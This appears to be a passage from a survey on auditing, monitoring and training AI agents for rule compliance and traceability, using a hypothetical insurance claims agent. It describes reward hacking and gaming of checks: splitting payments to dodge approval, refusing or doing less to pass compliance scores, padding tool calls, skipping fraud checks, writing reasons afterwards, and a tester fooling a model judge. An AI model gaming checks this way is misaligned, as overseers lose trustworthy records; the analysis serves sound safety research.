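| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 | 0.882 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.891 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.777 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 | 0.920 |
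| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 | 0.825 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.966 |

The ledger did at least as well as rereading by the same model on all eight sets, and the gain was statistically significant on four. The small model also lost accuracy when it reread traces against rules that didn't name the tool, while its results with ledgers hardly changed. When Nagarajan and colleagues made the 12B model list the relevant actions before judging the full trace, they found no significant difference from the ledger. Much of the benefit may come from listing the actions clearly, which the ledger does once but a model rereading the trace has to do for every rule.

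The number of tokens a ledger saves depends on how many rules need checking. Eight separate checks of a SHADE-Arena trace took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including those used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading the trace. A single check took slightly more tokens with a ledger. If the insurer already knows all its rules, it can put them into one request. In a test with ten rules, rereading the trace this way was about as accurate as using a ledger and took a similar number of tokens.

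The method would be less useful in practice than its AUC figures suggest. With the threshold set to allow at most about 10% false alarms, the ledger reader caught 60% of the SHADE-Arena violations that involved several facts. The 31B rereader caught 45% and the 12B rereader 6%.

A ledger can also omit a fact that a later rule needs. In one case, a ledger with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to a single line without the amounts. Even the prose ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file together with its action in only 71% of 611 cases. They did poorly on traces of agents operating a computer, where much of the evidence is in long files and command outputs (0.770, compared with 0.896 for the 12B rereader). When customers had switched on roaming themselves, ledgers often omitted who did it, and the reader then blamed the agent in 12 of 14 cases. At the insurer, a similar omission could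 make the manager's action look like the claims agent's. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces. They haven't tested agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger writer.

The experiment has a more basic limit in what it can show about rules without a formula. A script supplied the correct verdicts for all eight sets, so a script could have checked those rules perfectly from the original logs. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't compare the ledger with writing such code for each new rule. They did test two rules that required judgement, one against sharing private information and one against transactions the user hadn't requested. On those, the same model's AUC was 0.127 lower when it read the ledger than when it reread the trace.

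### Provoking violations with PROBE

Stored traces show only how an agent handled situations that have already come up. If no customer has pressed the claims agent to skip the fraud check, the insurer's traces won't show whether it would give in. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from October, trains a model to play a customer and lead an agent into breaking its rules. The paper calls this model an auditor, but "tester" is more accurate, because separate programs check the trace for broken rules.

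The agent under test books flights in a simulated system with eight tools and 20 rules. For instance, it may not quote prices in foreign currencies or change a booking without the customer's explicit confirmation. The tester sees only the conversation. In training, the tester earns a reward for each violation it provokes, based on severity. The same violation earns half as much the second time and nothing after that, so the tester can't keep collecting rewards for one easy omission. It also earns rewards for getting the agent to use more tools and for provoking rarer violations, and loses some for behaving unlike a real customer.

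In one successful conversation, the tester asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent asked for the city, but it also called the search tool without the required field, an error that nobody reading the conversation would have noticed.

Mishra and colleagues count how many of the 20 rules the agent broke at least once in 50 conversations. With fixed programs checking every rule, the results were:

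| Tester | Rules broken, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed scripts | 1 |
| Untrained 30B model | 7 |
| 30B model with example conversations | 9 |
| Trained 4B model | 11 |
| Fixed scripts by authors who knew what triggers each rule | 11 |
| 30B model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

Training clearly helped, since the 4B model found more than an untrained model several times its size. But a model that simply tried to book a flight exposed one more rule than the trained tester did, because it completed bookings and some rules apply only at that point. The trained tester rarely got that far. In one set of 50 conversations, the agent made 461 searches, three bookings and no cancellations. The insurer's comparable rules are those about payments, so the insurer would want to use both kinds of tester.

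The method also worked on other agents, but less well. Without further training, the tester exposed violations of 8 of the 20 rules by an agent from a different model family. On τ-bench, where Mishra and colleagues wrote ten rules of their own, training raised the number of different rules broken only from two to three, but total violations in 50 conversations rose from 13 to 29.

### A judge that was consistently wrong

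During training, a language model helped to judge four of PROBE's 20 rules. When asked about the same conversations repeatedly, it gave the same label more than 90% of the time. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases and agreed on 207, but the model's labels matched theirs on only 39.6% of those 207. The model reported 159 violations, of which 38 were real, a precision of 24%.

The worst result was for the rule on explicit confirmation, PROBE's closest equivalent to the insurer's approval rule. None of the violations the judge reported was real. With one of the three training methods, the tester also learned to produce conversations that the judge misread. Reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a simple program that looked for booking changes made without prior confirmation found none of them.

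This result covers one judge on four rules, and the readers in *Write Once, Check Many* did far better. It still shows that repeating a judge's verdicts does not test their accuracy. An insurer that wants to use a judge should first compare its verdicts with people's on a few hundred of the insurer's own cases, separately for each rule.

### Formulas and judges compared

| | Main errors | Cost of one check | Repeatability | Work for a new rule |
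| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | A wrong translation of the rule; anything that depends on meaning | Almost nothing | The same verdict every time | Someone has to write and test the formula |
| Model reads the whole trace | Missed and invented violations | About 30,000 tokens for a long trace | Verdicts can vary | One clear sentence |
| Model reads a ledger | The same, plus facts missing from the ledger | About 2,000 tokens, after writing the ledger | Verdicts can vary | One clear sentence |
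| PROBE | Violations that the tester can't provoke or the checks can't detect | Training and new conversations | Conversations vary | A check for each rule, and a safe test system |

Formulas work better than model judges for rules about payments, approvals and the order of steps. They need little enough computation to run before every call, and a failed check can show which call broke the rule. Elkoussy and Perez compared their formula for grounded answers with a model judge and found similar practical differences, though they don't claim that a formula can replace a judge of factual accuracy.

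The effort of writing formulas is harder to compare because AgentLTL's benchmark generated its rules automatically. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that experts would have to write the rules in a real deployment, and they haven't studied what happens when the experts make mistakes.

The scripts that Nagarajan and colleagues wrote to find the correct verdicts give some idea of those mistakes. One rule forbade changes to a reservation that the user hadn't named. The script looked for the six-character booking code, but users usually described their trip instead. Another script treated a flight from JFK as unrequested because the user had said "New York". They dropped both rules as too ambiguous. A separate fault matched some tool calls with the wrong results, and correcting it raised the number of violations of a spending rule from 64 to 79. They found that fault by independently writing the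 checks a second time, which would be a sensible precaution for any insurer too.

A model judge would probably have interpreted "New York" correctly, but nobody would have had to decide what "named" meant, and the judge might have applied the word differently from one trace to the next. The insurer may have to accept that inconsistency for a rule that depends on meaning. It can use a formula for the parts with exact answers, such as whether a message went outside the company, and use the judge only for the messages that did. Nagarajan and colleagues advise that a person should review the original trace before any decision with serious consequences.

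### Perfect compliance with a bad rule

An agent can score 1.0 and still do harm, because the rule itself may be wrong. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that a high score doesn't make a harmful procedure safe. The three payments of 800 euros would pass the insurer's formula, and so would a large payment that a manager had approved without reading anything.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the score as a safety certificate, but compliance is still worth measuring. To assign responsibility, an auditor needs to know both whether the agent followed the rule and whether the rule was any good. If the agent broke a sound rule, the insurer has to examine the agent and the harness, but if it followed a bad one, the people who wrote and approved the rule are responsible. Without a compliance check, the insurer couldn't easily tell these cases apart.

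An exact rule is also easier to correct. The insurer could write a version that adds up all payments on a claim and run it on last year's traces. If the traces contained payment amounts and claim numbers, this would show how often the agent had split payments and how many harmless claims the new version would have delayed.

A bad rule does more damage once the harness enforces it. If the manager is away and a claimant needs money for urgent treatment, the approval rule will block the payment every time. The insurer needs a person who can override the block, and the trace should record who overrode it and why.

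## Rewarding compliance and traceability in training

A harness that blocks a payment doesn't change the model, so the agent may attempt the same payment again. Training can change the model, and a few research groups have tried rewarding rule-following or traceability as well as task success.

### What a reward for success alone teaches

Suppose the claims agent gets a reward of 1 when the claimant receives the right sum and 0 otherwise. Splitting the payment to avoid the approval rule would then probably score higher on average than waiting for the manager. For example, if the manager answers in time in 80% of runs, an agent that waits averages 0.8 and one that splits the payment averages 1, so training would push the model towards splitting.

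*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far success and compliance can diverge. (Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.) Its benchmark, MAC-Bench, turns laws and security standards, including the GDPR and the EU AI Act, into 847 rules. Software then generates tasks with mock databases, servers and files, and logs everything the agent does. Many tasks also pressure the agent to break a rule, for example with an urgent order that seems to come from the chief executive.

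For $N$ runs, let $s_i$ be 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and let $V_i$ be the broken rules' share of the total weight, which is one minus the compliance score. The success rate, the compliance rate and the compliance-weighted success rate are

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{CR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i, \qquad \mathrm{CSR} = \mathrm{SR}\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,(1-\mathrm{CR})\bigr)$$

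The factor $\alpha$ sets the cost of breaking rules. At $\alpha = 1$, the value in the experiments, CSR is simply SR times CR. Under combined pressure from authority and urgency, five of the twelve models scored as follows:

| Model | Success | Compliance | Compliance-weighted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Gemini-3 | 97.1% | 28.4% | 27.6% |
| Claude-3.5 | 94.5% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
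| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.9% | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| Claude-3 | 91.4% | 52.1% | 47.6% |

Without pressure, GPT-5's compliance was 99.1%. The appeal to authority lowered compliance the most. Used alone, it caused an average drop of 48.8 percentage points across six models, compared with 34.7 for urgency.

CSR can mislead because it multiplies two averages. If 50 runs succeed by breaking every rule and 50 fail while keeping every rule, the success and compliance rates are both 0.5 and CSR is 0.25, although no run was both successful and compliant. An auditor would learn more from the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a rule.

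Zhao and colleagues also define a "Machiavellian Gap", meant to show whether an agent under pressure gives up compliance to protect its success:

$$\mathrm{MG} = \bigl|(\mathrm{CR}_{\text{base}} - \mathrm{CR}_{\text{adv}}) - (\mathrm{SR}_{\text{base}} - \mathrm{SR}_{\text{adv}})\bigr|$$

The subscripts stand for runs without and with pressure. The absolute value bars around the formula are a mistake because they remove the sign. An agent that follows every rule under pressure and therefore fails 60% more of its tasks gets a gap of 0.6, the same as an agent that keeps succeeding while its compliance falls by 60 points.

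The paper presents these results as a form of reward hacking, but it trains no models, so it shows the behaviour but not that rewards caused it. All twelve models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a reward based only on success would have scored GPT-5's runs as nearly perfect.

### What the harness can't supply

The MAC-Bench results lend some support to the objection that the insurer needs a better harness, not a better model. In AutoGen, a framework where a coordinator hands subtasks to other agents, GPT-4o's compliance under pressure was 38.5%. In ReAct, where a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting, the same model reached 72.1%, though its success fell from 96.8% to 88.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that in AutoGen each agent focuses on its own subtask and none keeps track of the whole rule.

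Blocking an action in software is also more dependable than training an agent to avoid it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two on simulated control tasks. When software overrode dangerous actions, there were no hard violations, by construction. When training only penalised those actions, the best version of a drone controller still had a violation rate of 35%, and the final version 59%. On an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best version's rate was close to zero. These controllers are very different from a claims agent, but in both cases trained behaviour has exceptions.

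Enforcing limits in the harness also has practical advantages over training. The insurer can lower the harness limit from 1,000 to 500 euros in minutes, while a model trained on the old limit may keep applying it. An insurer that rents its model from a vendor may not be able to train it.

But the harness can work only with what the model gives it. It can hold an unapproved payment and forward it to a manager, as Aegis does, but the model still writes the summary that the manager reads. The model also chooses whether to use a recorded tool or a script that bypasses the log, names the source behind a statement, and asks for help in cases that no formula covers. The harness can show that these are missing, but it can't produce them.

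Blocking forbidden calls also left most models with fewer correct answers in the AgentLTL experiments. An agent that rarely attempts such calls would rarely be blocked, so it would rarely lose correct answers this way.

### Training on the harness's verdicts

The two approaches can work together, because every refusal by a harness is also a label for a bad action. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used such labels to train an agent for banking, travel and office tasks. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that tools return, hoping that the agent will obey them. The method has four steps:

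1. The agent, a model with 8 billion parameters called Qwen3-8B, makes several attempts at each training task, 2,351 runs in all.
2. A program with the written rules replays each run and marks every call that it would refuse.
3. The model trains on runs that succeeded without a marked call.
4. The model then trains on pairs of runs from the same task. The good run is successful and compliant, and the bad run stops right after its first forbidden call. The algorithm makes the good run more likely relative to the bad one.

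The controls make this experiment valuable. Yu repeated the fourth step with other kinds of bad run and left the rest unchanged. These are the results on tasks that the model hadn't trained on, with the harness not blocking anything:

| Training | Runs with a forbidden call | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Successful and compliant runs | 28.8% | 40.2% |
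| The same, plus failed runs without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| The same, plus failed runs of any kind | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| The same, plus runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 39.9% |

Training on pairs was not enough by itself, since failed runs without a forbidden call didn't help. The information about rules helped mainly by giving the model examples of what not to do. Using it to filter successful runs made little difference (30.8% against 28.8%), because most of those runs already followed the rules.

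When Yu turned the harness's blocking back on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 39.2% before training. That drop is a good argument for training, but the block is still worth keeping because some runs still needed it.

The experiment also partly addresses the worry about changing rules. On tasks whose rules Yu had kept out of training, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, only 2.6 percentage points higher than for a model trained on those tasks. This result comes from a single training run.

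However, a serious loss in travel tasks is not visible in the averages. In the one training run for which Yu gives this breakdown, completion of travel tasks that require the agent to change something, such as making a booking, fell from 64.3% to zero. The overall figure hardly moved because completion rose from 12.9% to 23.7% on comparable office tasks and stayed at 25.0% in banking. An agent can reduce forbidden bookings by making fewer bookings of any kind.

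Yu concludes that an agent learns most from the harness's verdicts when it can succeed at a task without complying and when the restricted action is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden. The insurer's training tasks would therefore have to include both approved and unapproved large payments. Otherwise the agent might learn not to make any large payments.

Another weakness is that the same program labelled the training runs and counted the violations afterwards, and it is sometimes wrong. Of 71 successful runs that it marked, 26 contained only a change the user had requested.

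### A sum, a gate or a limit

Yu's method sorts runs into good and bad, but most reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each run. There are three common ways to combine success and compliance in one objective.

The choice matters partly because of how the training algorithm uses rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which both AgentLTL and TRACER use, the model attempts the same task several times. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

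$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Attempts that earn more than the group's average reward become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt earns the same reward.

**A weighted sum.** Elkoussy and Perez add up three terms to train a model with AgentLTL:

$$R = 0.5\,C + 0.25\,A + 0.25\,e^{-d}$$

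$C$ is the compliance score. $A$ is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The last term measures closeness to a model trace, a correct run the designers generated beforehand. The distance $d$ grows by 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool and by 0.5 for a right tool with wrong arguments. An identical trace therefore scores 1, and a trace with one missing call scores $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

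For the insurer, take a run that pays the right sum but skips the approval. With the weights from the previous section its compliance is 0.4, and one call is missing, so it earns $0.2 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.54$. A run that follows every step but gives the claimant a wrong answer at the end earns $0.5 + 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.775$. If the insurer cared more about answers and chose the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first run would earn 0.75 and the second 0.46, so the order would reverse:

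| Run | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Reward gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved and correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Correct but unapproved | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Compliant, with a wrong answer | 0.775 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Approval never arrives, no payment | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0 |

The approved and correct run ranks first in every column, but the weights matter when the agent can't count on approval. With AgentLTL's weights, asking is always better, because even a run that never gets an answer receives a higher reward than an unapproved payment. With the other weights, skipping the approval gets a higher average reward if the manager answers in fewer than about 63% of runs, so a busy claims department could end up training its agent to stop asking.

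*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, makes the general point that adding a fixed penalty to the reward does not enforce a limit. Training can still favour a run that breaks the limit if its task reward is high enough.

**A reward gate** sets the whole reward to zero if a condition fails. In the table, the conditions are a correct answer and full compliance, so a correct answer can't make up for a missing approval. However, a run that narrowly fails earns the same zero as one that fails badly. Before training, AgentLTL's model answered correctly 4.8% of the time on new versions of its training tasks. If every attempt had that chance, 46% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no correct answer, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under a gate. A gate therefore suits a model that already gets many runs right.

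**A limit on violations.** The insurer can also name the violation rate it will accept and ask for as much success as possible within it:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[A] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v] \le \delta$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a run breaks the rule, and $\delta$ is the limit, for example 0.01. The usual method subtracts a penalty $\lambda v$ from the reward and adjusts $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

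$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar v - \delta)\bigr)$$

The penalty rises when the measured violation rate $\bar v$ is above the limit and falls when $\bar v$ is below it, so nobody has to guess a weight. The factor $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that enforcing the limit with GRPO can distort the weights given to success and to each rule. The usual method adds success and penalties together, then divides by the spread of the group's rewards. A heavier penalty for one rule changes that spread, which also changes the weight of success and of every other rule. A stricter approval rule could thus weaken the rule on fraud checks. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise success and each kind of violation separately before adding them. This kept behaviour closer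 to the limits without loss of task performance in a grid game with lava tiles, a driving simulation and mathematical problems, none of which resembles office work.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost, which holds only on average, doesn't ensure compliance in each request. If the insurer made 10,000 large payments a year, a limit of 1% would allow 100 of them to go out without approval. That rate of violations may be acceptable for a rule against unnecessary database queries, but for the approval rule the insurer would want a gate in training and a block in the harness.

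The method also relies on an accurate count of violations. According to *Safety as a Budget* (2026), if the scorer is biased, its bias rather than the limit determines how strong the penalty is. The researchers corrected their scorer with a few hundred labelled responses and kept the penalty's weight from cancelling out in GRPO. With these changes, harmful outputs by a model that reads images and text fell to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO. If a scorer counts many violations that never happened, as the judge in PROBE did, the penalty could keep rising long after the agent has met the limit.

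Sometimes the insurer would want to limit a behaviour that its rules require, such as asking a person. An agent that asked the manager about every payment of 20 euros would be safe but useless. *CAPO* (2026), a paper on improving agents' instructions, limits the rate of requests to a human. For comparison, it also trains agents with a fixed penalty on such requests, measured from a target rate. Because every attempt in a group has the same target, comparing the attempts with each other cancels the target out, and each additional request counts against the agent even when it asks too rarely. A self-adjusting penalty avoids this by shrinking once requests fall below the target. The insurer's simplest solution is to penalise only requests that no rule calls for.

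### AgentLTL's fine-tuning

Elkoussy and Perez used the weighted sum to fine-tune Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 shorter versions of their benchmark's arithmetic workflows. The tasks covered 15 procedures, most with three to seven tool calls, and the model attempted each task 16 times.

| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
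| Trained procedures, new numbers | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained procedures, renamed tools | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Two procedures kept out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The gains on new procedures and renamed tools suggest that the model learned something more general than 15 fixed sequences. The share of correct answers also rose from 13.3% to 46.7% on one workflow type in the full benchmark that used tools absent from the training tasks.

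On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had often looped, repeatedly breaking the same rules on the order of calls, and some of the gain in compliance on this benchmark comes from eliminating those loops. Run length hardly changed on the other tests, so the improvement there must have another source.

Training didn't help with every workflow. One type, with loops inside loops and a choice between tools at each step, stayed at zero correct answers. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the reward gives no guidance when the model can't produce even part of a correct run. On a simpler nested loop that was among the trained procedures, correct answers fell from 85.7% to 14.3% (from six to one, out of only seven test tasks), and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560.

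The paper's explanation is that the untrained model made very short runs that happened to satisfy loose rules, while the trained model attempted the whole loop and failed. This could account for the fall in compliance, but it fits less well with six correct answers out of seven, because the answer depends on the loop's results.

The bigger gap is that Elkoussy and Perez report no run with a reward for correct answers alone, and none without the compliance term. The closeness term also rewards following the procedure, and the designers generated both that term and the rules from the same model trace. So the experiment shows that the whole reward works on these tasks, but not what the compliance score contributes. A reward for correct answers alone might also have raised compliance, because following the procedure is a good way to get the right answer in these tasks.

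The difficult case for the insurer is when breaking a rule gets the job done sooner, and the arithmetic tasks don't test that case. The experiments also used only one small model, and Elkoussy and Perez say they don't know whether the reward would work as well on larger ones.

### TRACER

Compliance with a procedure doesn't give an auditor the evidence behind an answer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, a paper from May, train a model to supply it. Their agent answers questions about pictures with seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. It attaches a provenance record to each sentence of its answer. The record names the tool call, the piece of evidence and one of three relations:

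- **Quotation:** the sentence repeats what the tool returned. Text recognition returns "Yamaha", and the sentence says that the sign reads "Yamaha".
- **Compression:** the sentence shortens a longer result without adding anything.
- **Inference:** the sentence follows from one or more results, for example through a calculation.

A checker tests whether the output has the right format, whether the cited call took place, whether the evidence really comes from that call, and whether it supports the sentence in the way the record claims. The reward is

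$$R = A \cdot T \cdot (1.0 + 0.5\,E)$$

Here $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if every record passes every check and 0 otherwise. $E$ is the share of the agent's tool calls that at least one valid record cites. The reward is zero if either $A$ or $T$ is 0, so a correct answer with one invented source gets no reward.

In one example, the agent must find out when a manufacturer shown in a picture first entered motorcycle racing. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the agent described the image, ran text recognition and searched the web, but cited only the description and the search. With $E$ at two thirds, such a run earns 1.33. After reinforcement learning, the agent skipped text recognition and gave the same correct answer from two calls, which earns 1.5.

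TRACER also gives credit to individual calls. The text that requests a call gets an extra 0.3 if a valid record cites that call and the answer passes both gates. In the first version of the motorcycle run, the description and the search would get the extra credit, but text recognition wouldn't. A reward for the whole run would treat all three calls alike.

The training data needed provenance records too. Yu and colleagues had a model write them for existing runs and then filtered out bad ones, partly by removing a cited piece of evidence and checking whether the answer or its provenance changed. About 60% of 23,655 candidates survived. The test set had 2,550 questions:

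| Training | Correct answers | Traceable answers | Provenance F1 | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on tool use only | 70.9% | – | – | 4,949 |
| Fine-tuning with provenance | 73.6% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 4,034 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3,486 |
| Without the citation term $E$ | 75.1% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 4,251 |
| Without the traceability gate $T$ | 74.6% | 91.7% | 82.8% | 3,839 |

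An answer counts as traceable if another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepts all its records. Provenance F1 combines the share of the agent's records that match the reference records and the share of the reference records that the agent found.

A gate could work here partly because most answers were already both correct and traceable after fine-tuning. Since 73.6% were correct and 77.5% were traceable, at least 51% had to be both, so most groups of eight attempts probably contained some that earned a reward. AgentLTL's small model did not start from a comparable level.

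Yu and colleagues say that the gate enforces faithful records. But the two bottom rows of the table show that removing it lowered the share of traceable answers by only 1.9 points, while removing the citation term lowered it by 6.3. Removing the gate probably had a small effect because the citation term counts only valid records, so the checker still influenced the reward. No experiment removed both, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from reinforcement learning on correct answers alone.

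The paper's headline comparison is with the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini, the best of the three, answered 54.4% correctly with tools, 23.8 points fewer than TRACER. All three are old by now, and none had trained on these questions. A model fine-tuned on tool use alone already beat them by more than 16 points. TRACER's 7.3-point gain over that fine-tuned model is the result that bears on provenance.

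An insurer couldn't adopt the reward unchanged. Suppose an agent makes four calls, one of them a fraud check that its message to the claimant has no reason to cite. If the agent cites the other three, its reward is 1.375. If it skips the fraud check and cites the same three, its reward is 1.5. The citation term discourages pointless calls, but some calls are necessary because a rule requires them, and the insurer would have to leave those out of the count.

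The gate also means that one wrong rejection by the checker can remove an answer's entire reward. TRACER's training and test answers have 2.57 records on average. If the checker wrongly rejected 5% of good records, about 12% of perfect answers would receive no reward.

### Rewarding the audit record itself

AgentLTL rewards following procedure, and TRACER rewards provenance for the sentences in an answer. Neither reward measures whether the trace contains what an auditor needs, such as the approver's name or the full delegation chain. A search found no experiment that rewards the completeness of the audit record, though one may exist.

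The nearest work is *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which describes an agent that collects reusable skills. Before adopting a new skill, the system records the tool calls and their arguments, the results or their fingerprints, the test outcomes, and the version of the program that checked them. The reward draws on this record, and an outsider could use the record to recompute the reward. The record justifies the reward, but the agent doesn't earn more for leaving a fuller one.

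Two other lines of work come close. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) proposes a trace format for training several agents together, with entries for human interventions and safety events, but the format is for publishing traces. PROBE trains only the tester, not the agent under test.

A reward for complete traces should cover only what depends on the agent, such as whether it uses recorded tools, refers to the approval when it requests a payment, and passes on the task's identifier when it hands over to another agent. The harness writes most of the trace, and training a model cannot restore a field that the harness drops.

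Training at least avoids the problem of the unknown total, because designers can run it in a test environment where they can count every effect. A reward based on that count would favour an agent that changed forty claim files through forty recorded calls over one that used a single script and left no trace of which files it had changed. The recorded calls would be slower and cost more, so the insurer would have to decide for which kinds of record the extra time and expense are worthwhile.

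## How a model can score well without being auditable

Training raises a score in whatever way is easiest, and the easiest ways to raise compliance and traceability scores often do not produce a usable trace. An agent can attempt less, which gives a checker less to fault, or record more, which gives the checker more to count. The agent can also improve its account of the work without improving the work itself.

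### Refusals and short traces

A refusal passes the grounding formula that Elkoussy and Perez use, because it contains nothing to check. A stricter prompt, which told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, raised pass rates without any training, and most of the additional passes were refusals. Gemma-4-31B's pass rate rose from 1.6% to 13.1% of runs, but only 3.4% of its runs were both grounded and correct. Qwen3.5-397B's pass rate rose from zero to 3.7%, with 0.3% of runs both grounded and correct.

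A poorly designed reward could train a model to refuse hard questions. For example, if a reward gives 0.5 for a grounded answer and 0.5 for a correct one, a refusal that counts as grounded earns 0.5 every time. On a hard question where an honest attempt is grounded in 50% of runs and correct in 30%, trying earns an average of only 0.4, so training would push the model towards refusing.

The obvious repair is to require the answer to name at least one thing:

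$$\mathrm{ent}(a) \neq \emptyset \;\wedge\; \forall e \in \mathrm{ent}(a):\; e \in \mathrm{out}(\tau)$$

An agent can satisfy this by naming a file that it read but that is irrelevant to the question. TRACER prevents this by giving no reward unless the answer is correct, but that rule can also penalize correct refusals. If the fraud service is down, for example, the agent should tell the insurer that it couldn't check. The training tasks therefore need to include some questions whose evidence is missing, and to count a refusal as correct if the trace shows that the agent looked for the evidence.

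Compliance scores have a similar weakness. If the insurer words its three rules as conditions on a payment, a run that pays nobody breaks none of them and scores 1.0. The banking and travel agent in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* behaved somewhat like this after training, when it stopped completing travel bookings.

To prevent this, the insurer can add duties to its prohibitions, for example that the agent must pay, reject or refer every claim within two days. But an agent can fulfil that duty by referring every claim to a person. The insurer can also report the number of rules a run triggered alongside its compliance score. An auditor would then see that a run that pays nobody scored 1.0 with zero rules triggered, which is no evidence that the agent follows the rules. However, a short trace may also mean that the agent acted where the harness doesn't record, and only a count of the agent's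 effects made outside the harness can reveal this.

### Padding

An agent can also raise its score by taking unnecessary actions. Say the harness records seven of eight relevant events and misses the manager's approval, which gives a coverage of 0.88. If the agent then makes ten harmless lookups and the harness records them all, coverage rises to 17 of 18, or 0.94, even though the approval is still missing.

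*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, describes a 4-billion-parameter search agent that was rewarded only for how well its answers matched the correct ones. It learned to issue many near-identical searches, which didn't improve its answers. Verma's fuller reward subtracts a penalty for each tool call and another for queries that resemble earlier ones.

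The second penalty would punish a necessary query at the insurer. If the manager takes three hours to approve a payment, the claims agent should repeat its identical query to the fraud service before it pays. A fixed list of links that the trace must contain, like the one in EmbodiedGovBench, resists padding better than a count does, because extra lookups don't raise the score. But someone has to write the list, and any link they forget earns no credit.

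The evidence for the penalties is also limited. Verma stopped the run without any of them after about 600 steps, paused a run that removed only the cost penalty after about 250, and had not yet started the run to test the penalty for repeated queries. The results don't show which penalty prevents the padding.

### Checks that find nothing

Penalties for unnecessary calls can lead an agent to skip useful ones. A fraud check that finds no fraud often gives the agent nothing to cite, and in the earlier TRACER example, skipping such a check raised the reward from 1.375 to 1.5.

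The loss from undetected fraud gives an agent enough reason to check only if fraud is common. Suppose that on a fraudulent claim, an agent that checks always detects the fraud, cites the check and earns 1.5, while an agent that doesn't check pays the fraudster and earns 0. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, checking earns an average of 1.38 and skipping the check earns 1.47. Checking earns more only when more than about 7.7% of claims are fraudulent.

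This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Yu and colleagues do report that reinforcement learning reduced tool calls on their test set by 548, while calls that ended in an error fell by only 81, so most of the reduction was in calls that had worked. They present the lower total as greater efficiency, but the totals don't show whether the missing calls were pointless or would have confirmed something.

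Leaving required checks out of the count would protect the fraud check, but not a precaution the agent takes on its own initiative, such as comparing the date on an invoice with the start of the policy. The insurer could let the agent cite checks that found no problem in an internal note. But then the agent could justify any pointless call by citing it in a note, and the reward would favour padding again.

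When a check finds nothing, the insurer can't tell from a single run whether it was a sensible precaution or a wasted call. The insurer can find out in a test environment by planting a warning in the reply to the check. If the agent makes the payment anyway, the check serves no purpose, regardless of the citation score.

### Reasons written afterwards

Audit records often include reasons for an agent's actions. If training rewards a model for giving reasons, the model can easily earn the reward by choosing an action first and then writing a convincing justification.

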